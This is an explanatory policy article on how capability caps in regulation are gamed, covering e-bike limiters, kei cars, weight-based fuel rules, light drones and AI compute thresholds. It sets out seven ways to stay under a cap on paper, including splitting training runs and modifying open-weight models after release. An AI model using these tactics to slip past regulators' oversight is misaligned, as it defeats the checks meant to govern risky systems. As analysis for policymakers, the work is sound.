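# How capability limits in regulation are gamed, from e-bikes and AI chips to AI models

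## What a capability cap is and why it invites gaming

A capability cap is a limit on measured performance that a product must stay under to belong to a lightly regulated category. Governments have written caps for electric bicycles, the computer chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) and, since 2023, AI models. A cap divides products into tiers, each with its own legal duties, and the lower tier's duties cost less to meet. Makers and buyers therefore have a reason to stay under the cap on paper while getting as much capability as they can. Boundary gaming means keeping the light duties of a lower tier while obtaining capability that legislators meant the higher tier to cover, whether lawfully or not.

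Electric bicycles are the simplest case. If two have the same motor, but software stops its assistance at 25 km/h on one and 45 km/h on the other, Dutch law treats the first as a bicycle and the second as a moped. The two can look very much alike, according to *What is a pedelec, a speed pedelec and an e-bike?*, a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute. Faiss (2019), in *Bosch Performance Line 2020*, reported that Bosch had based its motor for the faster category on its sporty CX motor, though the motors may differ in more than software.

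In the United States, a machine sold as a legal e-bike can stop qualifying as one when its owner changes a setting. *Exploring Electric Bicycle Safety Performance Data and Policy Options for California* (Agrawal and Fang, 2025), a study ordered by the state's legislature, describes one example, the Lyric Graffiti. Its seller advertised it as a legal e-bike with a top speed of 20 mph, but said owners could unlock it in the settings to reach 33 mph or more on private land. The California Attorney General's Office has warned parents that a fast two-wheeler sold as an e-bike may legally be a moped or a motorcycle.

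In Great Britain, the owner of an electric cycle that exceeds the limits must register, insure and tax it as a motor vehicle, and the rider needs a driving licence and a motorcycle helmet. *Electric Bikes*, a local leaflet from My Journey Wokingham, lists these duties and takes the strict view that a cycle with a switch for extra "off road" speed is already a motor vehicle.

### The four parts of a capped category

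In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list five questions for policymakers who want to regulate AI models: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. If the first two questions are combined, the list describes the parts of any capped category: a harm that legislators want to prevent, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, a threshold for that quantity, and duties that begin at the threshold.

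The table shows three examples. The British limits come from a UK government information sheet, *Electrically assisted pedal cycles (EAPCs) in Great Britain* (2015), and the two EU rules from Heim and Koessler.

| Product | Harm | Measured quantity | Line | Duties beyond the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cycle, Great Britain | Injuries from fast vehicles in untrained hands | Motor's continuous rated power; speed at which assistance stops | 250 watts; 15.5 mph | Registration, insurance, tax, licence, helmet |
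| Online platform, EU | Society-wide effects of very large services | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Assessment of systemic risks |
| General-purpose AI model, EU | Large-scale harm from very capable models | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |

In every row, the measured quantity differs from the harm. A motor's rated power does not itself injure anyone, and a platform with 44 million users is hardly safer than one with 46 million. US export officials have the same difficulty with AI chips. They express a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

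### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets their values. A computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Developers start with pre-training, a long run on broad data that gives the model its general knowledge, and then usually fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets. Inference, the computation that produces answers once the model is in use, is separate from training.

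One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens this total to the distance a car travels. In that comparison, a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed.

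In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They estimated the cost of that much computing at about $7 million in 2024, excluding staff and any computing beyond the main training run.

More computation has tended to produce more capable models because it lets a developer train a bigger model on more data. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Performance on practical tasks also tends to improve as loss falls, but much less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to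 zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

Compute is connected to harm through three links: compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. Each link is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The relationship also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubled training budget about every nine months, so more capable models fall under a fixed threshold each year.

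### Why governments draw lines anyway

The alternative is for officials to judge the danger of each product individually, which is slow, costly and hard for a maker to predict. A numerical limit avoids most of these problems. A bicycle factory can check the speed at which the motor cuts out before it ships anything. An AI developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the quantity of data. Duties such as cybersecurity can therefore apply during training, whereas the results of capability tests arrive later. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets, and that a high threshold spares small firms and universities, because only rich organisations can pay for very large training runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses a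 time-based threshold but acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain.

Choosing a measure involves a trade-off between how easy it is to apply and how closely it tracks the harm. Heim and Koessler propose matching the duties to the quality of the measure. A crude count should trigger light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then determine whether anything more demanding is necessary. This seems to us a sound design principle, but even light duties need a threshold at which they begin.

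*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes well-designed regulation as proportionate, with obligations that match the risk. A fixed threshold can only approximate this, because risk rises gradually with speed or computation while the duties begin all at once, at what economists call a notch. The jump in cost can be large. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. A company that keeps its product just below a threshold avoids the duties and gives up almost no capability.

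### Seven ways to game a cap

A firm can exploit each of the four parts. First, it can argue that its product falls outside the category the law regulates. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, Yew and colleagues recount, seed producers turned to radiation and mutation-causing chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. Second, the measured quantity leaves things out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, finds that every existing compute threshold for AI models counts training and none attaches a duty to inference. Third, the line is public and fixed, so engineers can design products to stay just under it. Fourth, the duties fall on a particular party at a particular moment. The AI Act puts most of them on the "provider" that brings a system or model to market, which gives a firm a reason to let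 someone else be the provider.

Seven mechanisms exploit these openings.

1. Design to the line: a maker chooses specifications so that the measured value comes out just under the cap.
2. Remove the limiter: an owner or dealer disables or deceives the software or hardware that holds a product below what its components could do, which is called derestriction when it happens after approval or sale.
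3. Mislabel: a seller puts the name or sticker of a lower tier on a product that exceeds that tier's limits.
4. Use what is not counted: a developer gets capability from something the measure omits, such as extra computation while a model is answering.
5. Split: an operator breaks one large activity into parts that each fall below the limit, a practice that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring" when the activity is an AI training run.
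6. Modify after release: someone changes what a product can do once the legal checks are over, for instance by training a published AI model further.
7. Manage the test: a maker arranges for a product to behave differently under measurement, as Volkswagen did with devices that lowered its cars' emissions during testing.

They often work in combination. The seller of an unlockable e-bike designs it to fall just within the speed limit when sold, then leaves the buyer to remove the limiter so that it can go faster.

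### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary design

A company can game a rule through avoidance, which stays within the rule's wording, or through evasion, which breaks the rule and depends on not being caught. Volkswagen's test devices were an example of evasion. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler used avoidance when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental requirements.

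Yew and colleagues study conduct that falls between the two, and use an existing term for it, "avoision". They count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and makes economic sense. The AI Act makes such conduct attractive. Fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which gives a firm a strong reason to obey the wording, but compliance is expensive, so it has little reason to go further.

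People can disagree about which side of the boundary a practice falls on, and the answer can change. Some makers of powerful two-wheelers claimed that their products were legal e-bikes as long as they left the factory in a slow mode. *The E-Bike Problem is an E-Moto Problem* (2025), from the US bicycle industry's trade association, PeopleForBikes, rejects this claim, arguing that a vehicle that is too fast or too powerful in any mode was never an electric bicycle. California's legislature settled part of the argument with Senate Bill 1271, which took effect in January 2025 and made an arguable sales practice plainly unlawful without any change to the vehicles. Sellers there may no longer describe a vehicle as an electric bicycle if its manufacturer intends it to be modifiable beyond the limits.

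The word "intends" matters because a motor that can exceed the limits is normal engineering and proves little about the manufacturer's intent. Experts told Agrawal and Fang that manufacturers generally rely on software to keep their products within the limits, even those that offer no easy way to unlock them.

Many products also fall below a cap for reasons unrelated to it. An AI company may train a small model because small models are cheap to run. Heim and Koessler regard falling compute requirements as natural progress, not circumvention, and argue that gaming the count is mostly self-defeating because, with a given method, less training compute yields a less capable model. Yew and colleagues are less confident. They cite small models that perform as well as larger ones, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires much of the other's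 ability. Heim and Koessler's argument applies only while the method stays the same, and a cap gives developers a reason to look for new methods. Distillation also yields the same product whether a company uses it to save money or to stay under 10²⁵.

Telling gaming from ordinary design requires evidence of what makers would have done without the limit. One sign is bunching, an unusual number of products just on the favourable side of the limit. Outsiders can look for it in published specifications, but at most it shows that the limit influenced somebody, not whether anyone broke the rule. A popular component or a round number can also produce a cluster. Detecting bunching requires many products, so the method suits cars better than the largest AI models. Internal documents, such as an email that gives the legal limit as the design target, are better evidence of intent, but they tend to surface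 only in lawsuits, investigations and leaks.

A design change soon after a rule change is often the most practical clue. Super73, an e-bike maker, told customers that anyone who paired its app with a bike after January 1, 2025 would be unable to leave the legal mode in which the company sold it. Senate Bill 1271 took effect that day, so the faster modes had evidently been a commercial choice that the company reconsidered when the law changed. Super73 was coming into compliance, but the same comparison of dates can expose a maker that redesigns a product to stay just under a new cap. The evidence is stronger if similar products don't change in places without the new rule.

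There is not yet much evidence of any of these kinds for AI models. Yew and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, found little documented avoision under the AI Act and often had to argue from precedents in other fields, because firms were still working out how to respond to the Act.

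## Products designed to sit just under the line

The simplest way to game a cap is to design a product that passes an honest test. This is avoidance at most, and perhaps not even that, since legislators may have wanted a slower bicycle or a lighter drone. Judging a particular case requires knowing how much the limit affected the design and what the maker changed to comply.

### How far a notch reaches

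Suppose a maker of electric bicycles would earn most from a model that assists the rider up to a speed x₀. The law sets a lower cap, x*, and selling anything faster costs the maker an extra F per bicycle in approvals and other requirements. Building at the cap avoids F but makes the bicycle slower than the ideal by d = x₀ − x*. The maker then loses (k/2)d² in profit, where k measures how much buyers care about the lost speed.

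The loss grows with the square of the shortfall because profit peaks at x₀ and is nearly flat around the peak. Giving up 1 km/h costs very little, and giving up 10 km/h costs a hundred times as much. The maker builds at the cap whenever (k/2)d² is less than F, or equivalently when d is less than √(2F/k).

With a cap of 25 km/h and invented but not unreasonable values of F = 200 euros and k = 4 euros per (km/h)², the notch reaches √(400/4) = 10 km/h above the cap.

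| Speed the maker would prefer | Profit lost by building at 25 km/h | Cost of crossing | What the maker builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 km/h | €8 | €200 | 25 km/h |
| 31 km/h | €72 | €200 | 25 km/h |
| 35 km/h | €200 | €200 | Either |
| 37 km/h | €288 | €200 | 37 km/h |

Every maker that would otherwise have chosen a speed up to 10 km/h above the cap builds exactly at the cap. If these makers' preferred speeds are spread evenly over that range, each gives up an average of about 67 euros of profit to avoid a cost of 200 euros.

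The affected range is proportional to the square root of F, the cost of crossing the line, so lighter duties shrink it less than proportionally. Cutting F to a quarter of its former size, 50 euros, only halves the range to 5 km/h. The government would have to cut F to 2 euros to get the range down to 1 km/h. Even modest duties can therefore affect the design of many products if buyers don't care much about the last bit of capability.

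### Estimating bunching from the spike

Suppose that without the cap, makers would have offered 20 models for each 1 km/h of speed. With the cap, the 200 models that would have fallen between 25 and 35 km/h are designed for 25 instead, so a chart of models by speed has a spike at 25 and a gap from there to 35. Above 35 the chart is unchanged, because a fixed charge does not change the best speed for a maker that has decided to pay it.

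An analyst who sees only the second chart can work backwards by dividing the 200 extra models by the normal density of 20, which gives a range of 10 km/h. If the analyst also knows that crossing costs 200 euros, then k must be 2F/d², or 4. The analyst can thus use the size of the spike to work out how cheaply makers can give up capability, which is hard to learn by asking them.

Nobody observes the normal density, so researchers have to estimate it. Kleven and Waseem did this in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012) for Pakistan's income tax, under which crossing into a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. They sorted taxpayers into narrow income bins and excluded the bins near each threshold, where the tax had plainly distorted the counts. They then fitted a smooth polynomial curve to the remaining bins and used it to predict the counts in the excluded ones. The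 excess is the actual count just below the threshold minus the predicted count. Economists developed this method for taxes, but Kleven notes in his review, *Bunching* (2016), that it is spreading to many other fields.

In practice, the range just above a threshold is rarely empty. People with incomes just above each Pakistani tax threshold could have taken home more by earning less. About 90% of the wage earners in that range stayed there anyway, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's income. They calculate that without these frictions, the spikes in the number of wage earners just below the thresholds would have been ten times as large.

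Product data are harder to correct in this way. A bicycle at 27 km/h might come from a maker that has not yet redesigned its range, or from one whose customers highly value the extra 2 km/h, and it is impossible to tell which from the published specifications. A small spike just below a cap is therefore weak evidence that the cap has little influence, especially soon after it takes effect.

### Fuel-economy ratings and heavier Japanese cars

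The best evidence comes from cars, because governments record their specifications. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied two American policies that treat cars differently on either side of set fuel-economy thresholds: the Gas Guzzler Tax, which a maker owes on cars with poor fuel economy, and the mandatory fuel-economy label. They found that automakers manipulated ratings precisely enough for cars to just qualify for the better treatment. Cars just above and just below a threshold burn almost the same amount of fuel, so the tax saving can far exceed any public benefit.

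Japan's government set fuel-economy targets in steps by weight, with easier targets for heavier cars. A maker could therefore get an easier target by adding enough weight to move a car up a step, even though the added weight made the car use more fuel.

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined every new vehicle model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 configurations a year. They counted the configurations by weight in 10 kg bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the thresholds. At 1,520 kg, where the fuel-economy target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, there were 3.75 times as many configurations as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many.

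In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with different thresholds, and the spikes moved to the new thresholds. Popular components and round numbers can't easily explain that shift.

Ito and Sallee estimate that makers increased the weight of about 10% of models, by 110 kg on average. The 110 kg figure is probably too low, because they assumed that no car moved up by more than one step.

The extra weight protects a car's occupants but endangers everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of this danger at about $2,000 per altered car by multiplying the extra 110 kg by an estimate of how much added weight raises the chance of a fatal crash, and then by $9.3 million per life. For a tenth of the 5 million new cars sold each year, the total is roughly $1 billion a year and about a hundred additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

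Ito and Sallee acknowledge that this figure is rough. Their data cover models, not sales, so it is an assumption that a tenth of models means a tenth of cars sold. In another draft, they put the loss at $1,500 per altered car and $700 million a year. Even the lower estimate is large for a side effect of a fuel-saving policy.

The 2009 reform also created a second test. Buyers received a subsidy of about $1,000 for any model that beat the target for its weight, so a maker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012. Most ordinary cars that gained the subsidy had become more economical and heavier, and they usually ended up just over the subsidy threshold.

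Ito and Sallee used these choices to estimate a loss function with the same squared form as the one in the bicycle example. In its simplest version, moving a car 100 kg from its preferred weight costs the maker and buyer together about $1,600. By the square-root formula, a $1,000 subsidy would make it worthwhile to add nearly 80 kg to a car that needed no other change to qualify.

Japan set its targets in steps by weight to even out the burden, because a single target for all cars would have been much more expensive for makers of large ones. When Ito and Sallee simulated a rule that every model must meet, the weight-based version cost less than a flat standard with the same average fuel saving, although changes in weight accounted for about 30% of its cost. The cheapest option was a flat standard under which firms that beat the target could sell credits to firms that missed it. The weight-based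 system cost twice as much as this option, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a University of Chicago account of the published paper.

### Kei cars

Japan also has a vehicle class that exists because of a cap, the kei car ("kei" means light). The government introduced it in 1949 to make driving affordable for most families. According to Web Japan's *Tiny Titans*, owners pay less tax and insurance on a kei car, which may be at most 3.4 metres long, 1.48 metres wide and 2 metres tall, with an engine of no more than 660 cc. Inovev's *Japan Mobility Show 2025*, a consultancy's market note, adds a power limit of 64 horsepower.

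Makers responded by building a range of vehicles within these dimensions, including boxy hatchbacks, small pickups and microvans. Ito and Sallee note that no car on sale in the United States in 2010 would have qualified. Even the two-seat Smart's 1.0-litre engine was too large. *Japan's New Car Sales Rise by 3.3% in 2025* reports that buyers in Japan bought 1,667,360 kei vehicles in 2025, more than a third of the 4,565,777 new vehicles sold.

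Makers of Japan's kei cars design to the limit on a very large scale, and this mostly served the rule's purpose. The government wanted small, cheap vehicles, and a maker can't meet a limit on length and width without building a small one. Culmer (2025), in *The genesis of Japan's miniature kei cars*, writes that EU leaders have accepted an industry proposal for a class of small, low-cost cars inspired by kei cars.

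Inovev notes that the kei car definition has no weight limit, so an electric kei car can carry a heavy battery. That gap seems minor if the aim is affordability, but more serious if officials later treat kei status as a sign that a car poses little danger to pedestrians or causes little wear on roads.

Kei cars also show how the same makers behaved under different schedules. Under the older fuel-economy steps, kei cars bunched at weight thresholds like other cars, with about twice the expected number of kei configurations at 830 kg. After 2009 the targets were nearly the same across most kei weights, so makers gained almost nothing by adding weight. Most of the kei cars that earned the new subsidy became more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter. Ito and Sallee caution that kei buyers may simply care more about fuel, but the contrast is what one would expect if the steps had caused the weight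 gain.

### Light trucks in the United States

American fuel-economy law has long set easier targets for light trucks than for cars, on the reasoning that people who haul loads or drive off-road, such as farmers and builders, need vehicles that burn more fuel. But the category depends on features such as cargo space, four-wheel drive and ground clearance, which a maker can give to a family vehicle. The 2001 Chrysler that Yew and colleagues cite was one product of this definition. Sport utility vehicles, many of which qualify as trucks, became ordinary family transport.

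To the extent that makers moved family vehicles across the line, they defeated its purpose, because a vehicle used to take children to school gets an allowance intended for work vehicles. The country then burns more fuel than it would if that vehicle had to meet the car target.

It is much less certain how much of the shift the rule caused, because makers had other good reasons to build large vehicles. Michigan Public (2025) reports that critics blame fuel-economy rules for larger vehicles, but also that automakers earn more on them and that Americans have shown little interest in small ones. Subcompacts, the smallest cars on sale in the US, make up less than 1% of the market. Daimler's cheap, tiny Smart fortwo disappeared in 2019 after about a decade of disappointing sales.

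The Japanese results don't settle the American question either. US targets now also vary with a vehicle's footprint, the rectangle between its four tyres, but they change smoothly, so there are no thresholds at which to look for spikes. High acknowledges that before the Japanese study there was little concrete evidence, beyond the general trend, that footprint rules enlarge vehicles. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering-based simulation that predicted larger footprints as a major response to tighter American standards. The simulation forecasts what makers would find profitable and doesn't address the boundary between cars and trucks. The truck definition probably contributed to the shift, but how much is unknown.

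### Drones under 250 grams

In 2015 a task force advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that owners register drones of 250 grams or more, because a falling drone could hit someone on the head. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017), a critique of the limit, explains that the task force started from an impact energy of 80 joules, which it estimated had a 30% chance of killing a person struck on the head, and then looked for a weight that represented the same risk. A 250-gram object has that much energy at about 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The task force preferred weight because it was "easy to understand and apply", according to its report, as quoted by Design World.

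DJI, a large drone maker, built its Mini series to weigh just under the limit, which makes the drones more attractive to buyers. Americans who fly them for recreation don't have to register them or equip them with Remote ID, a system that broadcasts a drone's identity and position (DroneDJ, 2025).

DJI's Mini 5 Pro drone, launched in September 2025, came so close to the 250-gram limit that its legal status became unclear. DJI gave the weight as 249.9 grams, plus or minus 4 grams. Heise online's *DJI Mini 5 Pro* reports that a press release before the launch gave the weight as 254 grams, which DJI called a mistake. It also reports that several customers then weighed their drones and found them above 250 grams.

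Regulators disagreed about whether to allow a margin over the limit. An official at the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, told a drone news site that the technical standard for the lightest class allows a 3% tolerance. DroneXL (2025) calculated that this makes the real limit 256.9 grams. The FAA told TechRadar (*Is the DJI Mini 5 Pro really a legal nightmare?*) that it allows no margin and that owners must check the take-off weight themselves. The agency's limit is 0.55 pounds, or 249.48 grams, so a Mini 5 Pro at its advertised weight is slightly too heavy. Another report by DroneXL (2025) found that Canada and the United Kingdom also require registration for units above 250 grams, while Australia requires it only for commercial or work flights.

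The few grams in dispute add very little physical danger. At the same speed, a 254-gram drone hits with 1.6% more energy than a 250-gram one. But a maker that leaves no margin still exposes its customers to duties they thought they had avoided, because the customers are the ones who must register.

The limit has served its original purpose fairly well. It gave DJI a reason to make its drones lighter, and a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. But the limit misses risks that depend on more than weight. A light drone that hits someone at high speed can still deliver more than 80 joules. A better camera or longer range can also make a small drone more useful for spying without bringing it any closer to the limit, so it stays exempt from Remote ID as well as registration.

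### Success and distortion

A cluster of products just under a cap can be a sign that the cap is working. If legislators want fewer fast bicycles among untrained riders, a maker that replaces a 31 km/h model with a 25 km/h one has done what they wanted, whatever its motive. Legislators often choose a cap because they expect makers to redesign their products, and a product that is safer by design needs less policing than one whose safety depends on a licence and a careful owner.

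The bicycle example can show whether such a redesign is worth its cost. Suppose each extra km/h causes 20 euros of harm to other people over a bicycle's life. Slowing a bicycle by d km/h then prevents 20d euros of harm and costs the maker 2d² euros in profit. Compared with having no rule, the harm prevented exceeds the lost profit as long as d is below 10, so every redesign in the example is worthwhile. If the harm is only 10 euros per km/h, the break-even point falls to 5, and makers that would have preferred 31 or 34 km/h lose more than the public gains. A notch can therefore change products too much even when the change is in the right direction, which is one argument for duties that rise gradually.

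Japan's fuel-economy rules rewarded added weight, even though each extra kilogram increased both fuel use and the danger to others. The rules used weight to adjust the target, not to measure the harm, so bunching at the weight thresholds could not count as success. The allowance for weight did, however, spread the cost of compliance more evenly. The truck definition has a similar flaw, since fitting four-wheel drive and raising a vehicle do nothing to save fuel.

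Designing to the line is a success when makers can reach the favourable side only by reducing the harm itself, and when the reduction is worth what they and buyers give up. It is a distortion when makers get there by changing something else, such as a rating or a vehicle's weight, or when they make up the lost capability in a form the limit doesn't measure. The same question arises for chips designed to meet export-control limits. Many cases are mixed. Lighter drones, for example, are safer if they fall but harder to identify.

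The reduction in capability also has to last after the sale. An owner can't easily make a kei car bigger, but can restore the speed of a bicycle limited only by software.

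## E-bikes with removed limiters and motorcycles sold as e-bikes

Some owners remove the limiter from an e-bike that was legal when they bought it, and some sellers market a vehicle as an e-bike even though it never met the legal limits. The difference matters for enforcement because shop inspections can't stop owners from removing limiters at home.

### The limits and what a rider gains by staying inside them

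The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013), which sets the EU's approval rules for mopeds and motorcycles, exempts pedal-assisted bicycles whose motors have a continuous rated power of no more than 250 watts. The motor must also stop when the rider stops pedalling, and its assistance must decrease as the bicycle speeds up and end before 25 km/h. Makers build to a matching technical standard, EN 15194. Great Britain has the same power and speed limits, and California's are higher.

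| Category | Motor power | Assistance ends at | Can the motor drive the bicycle without pedalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 250 W | 25 km/h (15.5 mph) | No, except for starting, up to 6 km/h |
| Great Britain | 250 W | 15.5 mph | Only with separate vehicle approval |
| California, Class 1 | 750 W | 20 mph | No, except in a slow walking mode |
| California, Class 2 | 750 W | 20 mph | Yes, with a throttle |
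| California, Class 3 | 750 W | 28 mph | No, except in a slow walking mode |

A motor can sustain its continuous power indefinitely but its peak power only briefly. Peak power is always much higher, according to Agrawal and Fang. California's law doesn't specify whether its 750 watts refers to continuous or peak power, a gap highlighted in *MTI Electric Bicycle Safety Study Identifies Illegal, Over-Powered Devices as Key Problem* (2025), the Mineta Transportation Institute's press release for their study.

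*EPACs that do not comply with the spirit of the EU standards* (2025), by the European bicycle industry's association, CONEBI, lists the benefits of staying in the class. Riders in most EU countries avoid the same licence, registration, insurance and helmet requirements as riders in Britain, and they may use cycle paths. Makers avoid motor-vehicle approval, which includes proving that parts such as the frame and fork withstand fatigue.

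Californians need no licence or registration for any of the three e-bike classes. State law sets no minimum age for Class 1 and Class 2, but Class 3 riders must be at least 16 and wear a helmet. More powerful machines often can't be ridden legally on the road. Agrawal and Fang explain that most of them don't meet the safety standards for mopeds and motorcycles, which cover equipment such as mirrors, turn signals and brakes. Even owners willing to register and insure such a machine therefore usually can't, so they have little reason to admit what it is.

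### What removing a limiter achieves

An e-bike's controller, a small computer, controls how much power the motor gets. It reads the bicycle's speed from a sensor and reduces the power as the speed approaches the limit, even though the motor could keep assisting. Derestriction usually means changing the limit in the software or giving the controller a false speed, without modifying the motor.

A rough calculation shows how much speed the limiter holds back. On level ground without wind, a cyclist's effort goes mainly into overcoming air resistance, which takes power proportional to the cube of speed. For an upright rider and bicycle weighing 100 kg together, the total power is about P = 0.36v³ + 5.9v, where P is in watts, v is in metres per second, and the second term is the power needed to overcome the tyres' rolling resistance.

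| Speed | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 25 km/h (15.5 mph) | 160 W |
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 310 W |
| 45 km/h (28 mph) | 780 W |
| 75 km/h (47 mph) | 3,400 W |

A person pedalling at a reasonable pace supplies about 100 watts. A European motor at its full 250 watts brings the total to 350 watts, enough for 34 km/h. A 750-watt Californian motor brings it to 850 watts, enough for 46 km/h (29 mph). Removing the limiter therefore raises the top speed of a legal European e-bike by about a third and that of a Californian Class 2 model by nearly half. Both can go somewhat faster for short periods at peak power.

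The power limit thus still restricts an e-bike's speed after the speed limiter is removed, but much less in California. Even the speed gained in Europe matters for safety, because a bicycle has nearly twice as much kinetic energy at 34 km/h as at 25 km/h. CONEBI warns that makers don't design brakes and frames for sustained riding above the speed limit.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on some accounts of derestriction. Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed police warn* (2026) quotes an importer as saying that its bicycles "leave the shop fully compliant" and that users then unlock up to three times the legal speed. But riding at that speed, 75 km/h, takes more than thirteen times the legal motor rating of 250 watts. A crouching rider needs less power, but still far more than 250 watts. Either the speeds are exaggerated or the motors were far too powerful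 when sold, in which case the bicycles were never compliant.

### Who derestricts, and why

The most detailed figures come from the Czech Republic. In *Users of modified pedelecs*, Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,006 complete interviews with e-bike riders, some online and some in the field, and found that 10% had modified bicycles. Modification was more common among men, younger riders and people who rode longer distances each year. In Germany, experts put the share of tuned e-bikes at 5 to 10%, according to Velomotion's trade-press article *The dangerous game with speed* (2023).

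Both figures are uncertain. Even if the Czech sample were random, the margin of error on 10% would be about two percentage points either way. The actual error could be larger, because people choose whether to answer a questionnaire and some who have broken the law will not admit it. The comparison between modified and standard bicycles includes only about a hundred owners of modified ones.

Bucsuházy and colleagues found that those owners gave less favourable answers on helmet use, drinking before riding and crash experience. This doesn't show that the extra speed caused the crashes, because people who ride further have more opportunities to crash on any bicycle, and someone who rides after drinking may take other risks too. Derestriction probably attracts risk-takers and also makes their riding more dangerous, but this kind of survey can't separate the two effects.

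Lower helmet use makes the extra speed more dangerous. A bicycle helmet cuts the risk of fatal brain injury by 70%, according to SWOV's *What measures may improve safety pedelec riders*, which also lists preventing tuning as a safety measure.

Riders remove limiters for several reasons. Some delivery riders in Britain use illegally modified e-bikes to complete orders quickly enough to earn even a minimum wage, according to Cycling Scotland's *The truth about e-bikes* (2025). Teenagers' motives are often social. *That e-bike you bought your teen might be an illegal electric motorbike* (Pojani and Buning, 2026) describes fast machines as status symbols on TikTok and mentions peer pressure from group rides organised through social media.

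People who fit neither description also remove limiters. SBS's *Modified and dangerous*, an Australian news report, describes a man who bought e-bikes for himself and his wife from a Sydney shop and modified both after learning how from online videos. When the modification is this easy to learn, the main deterrents are the chance of being caught and the consequences.

CONEBI lists the possible penalties as fines, a criminal record, loss of the driving licence and loss of insurance cover. Losing insurance cover could ruin someone who injures a pedestrian, but the penalties are easy to ignore because most owners will probably never face them.

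### The makers' countermeasures

European makers share a reason to stop people from removing limiters. If governments come to see e-bikes as disguised mopeds, every rider could lose the legal status of a cyclist, and CONEBI has stated this fear. Its members helped put explicit anti-tampering requirements into the 2017 version of EN 15194. In 2021, many European makers of e-bike motors also committed to taking all necessary measures against tuning.

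One countermeasure is a plausibility check, in which the software looks for sensor readings that are inconsistent with each other. According to Velomotion, when Bosch's system detects tampering, it displays an error code and reduces the motor's help until the owner has ridden for 90 minutes. After two more detections, only a dealer can unlock the system. Brose, another motor maker, offers an optional additional sensor to detect excessive speed.

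One strength of this response is that it makes tampering inconvenient without stranding a rider whose sensor has failed, and becomes stricter only when the problem recurs.

But sellers of tuning kits already offer products that get past the checks by simulating a false speed. The maker must then find a new inconsistency to look for, and the sellers must find a way to hide it. The sellers have an advantage because a kit only needs to defeat systems already on the road, while the maker has to protect bicycles it sold years ago. Developers of open-weight AI models face a harder version of this problem because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

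Suppliers in Germany can legally sell tuning kits if they state that buyers may use the modified bicycle only on private property. Velomotion adds that e-bikes, unlike cars, have no regular compulsory inspection, so a modification may go unnoticed until the owner visits a workshop. Mechanics also have little reason to report a paying customer.

### Vehicles that were never e-bikes

Many of the fastest machines need no tuning kit. The Segway Xyber, which its maker markets as an electric bike, has an advertised top speed of 35 mph and a motor power of 3,000 watts with one battery or 6,000 with two. The larger figure is eight times California's limit for e-bike motors. The maker warns on its website that the vehicle is for off-road use only.

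Sellers often offer a slow mode for the street and a faster one labeled something like "off-road". Streetsblog NYC's *The ‘Problem’ With E-Bikes* found a New York shop advertising one model as "the pinnacle of Class 2 e-bike experiences" and listing its top speed as 34 mph on "closed courses". Onyx sells a vehicle with a 65 mph sport mode. The company restricts every mode above 20 mph to off-road use, but a popular YouTuber filmed himself riding an Onyx at about 40 mph on the Brooklyn Bridge bicycle path.

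A vehicle that can switch between a slow and a fast mode can pass inspection in the slow one, much as some other products behave differently when tested. A disclaimer that the fast mode is only for private tracks also shifts responsibility to the buyer. This appeals to sellers because riding fast on a private track is legal, and nobody can prove at the time of sale that a customer has no access to one.

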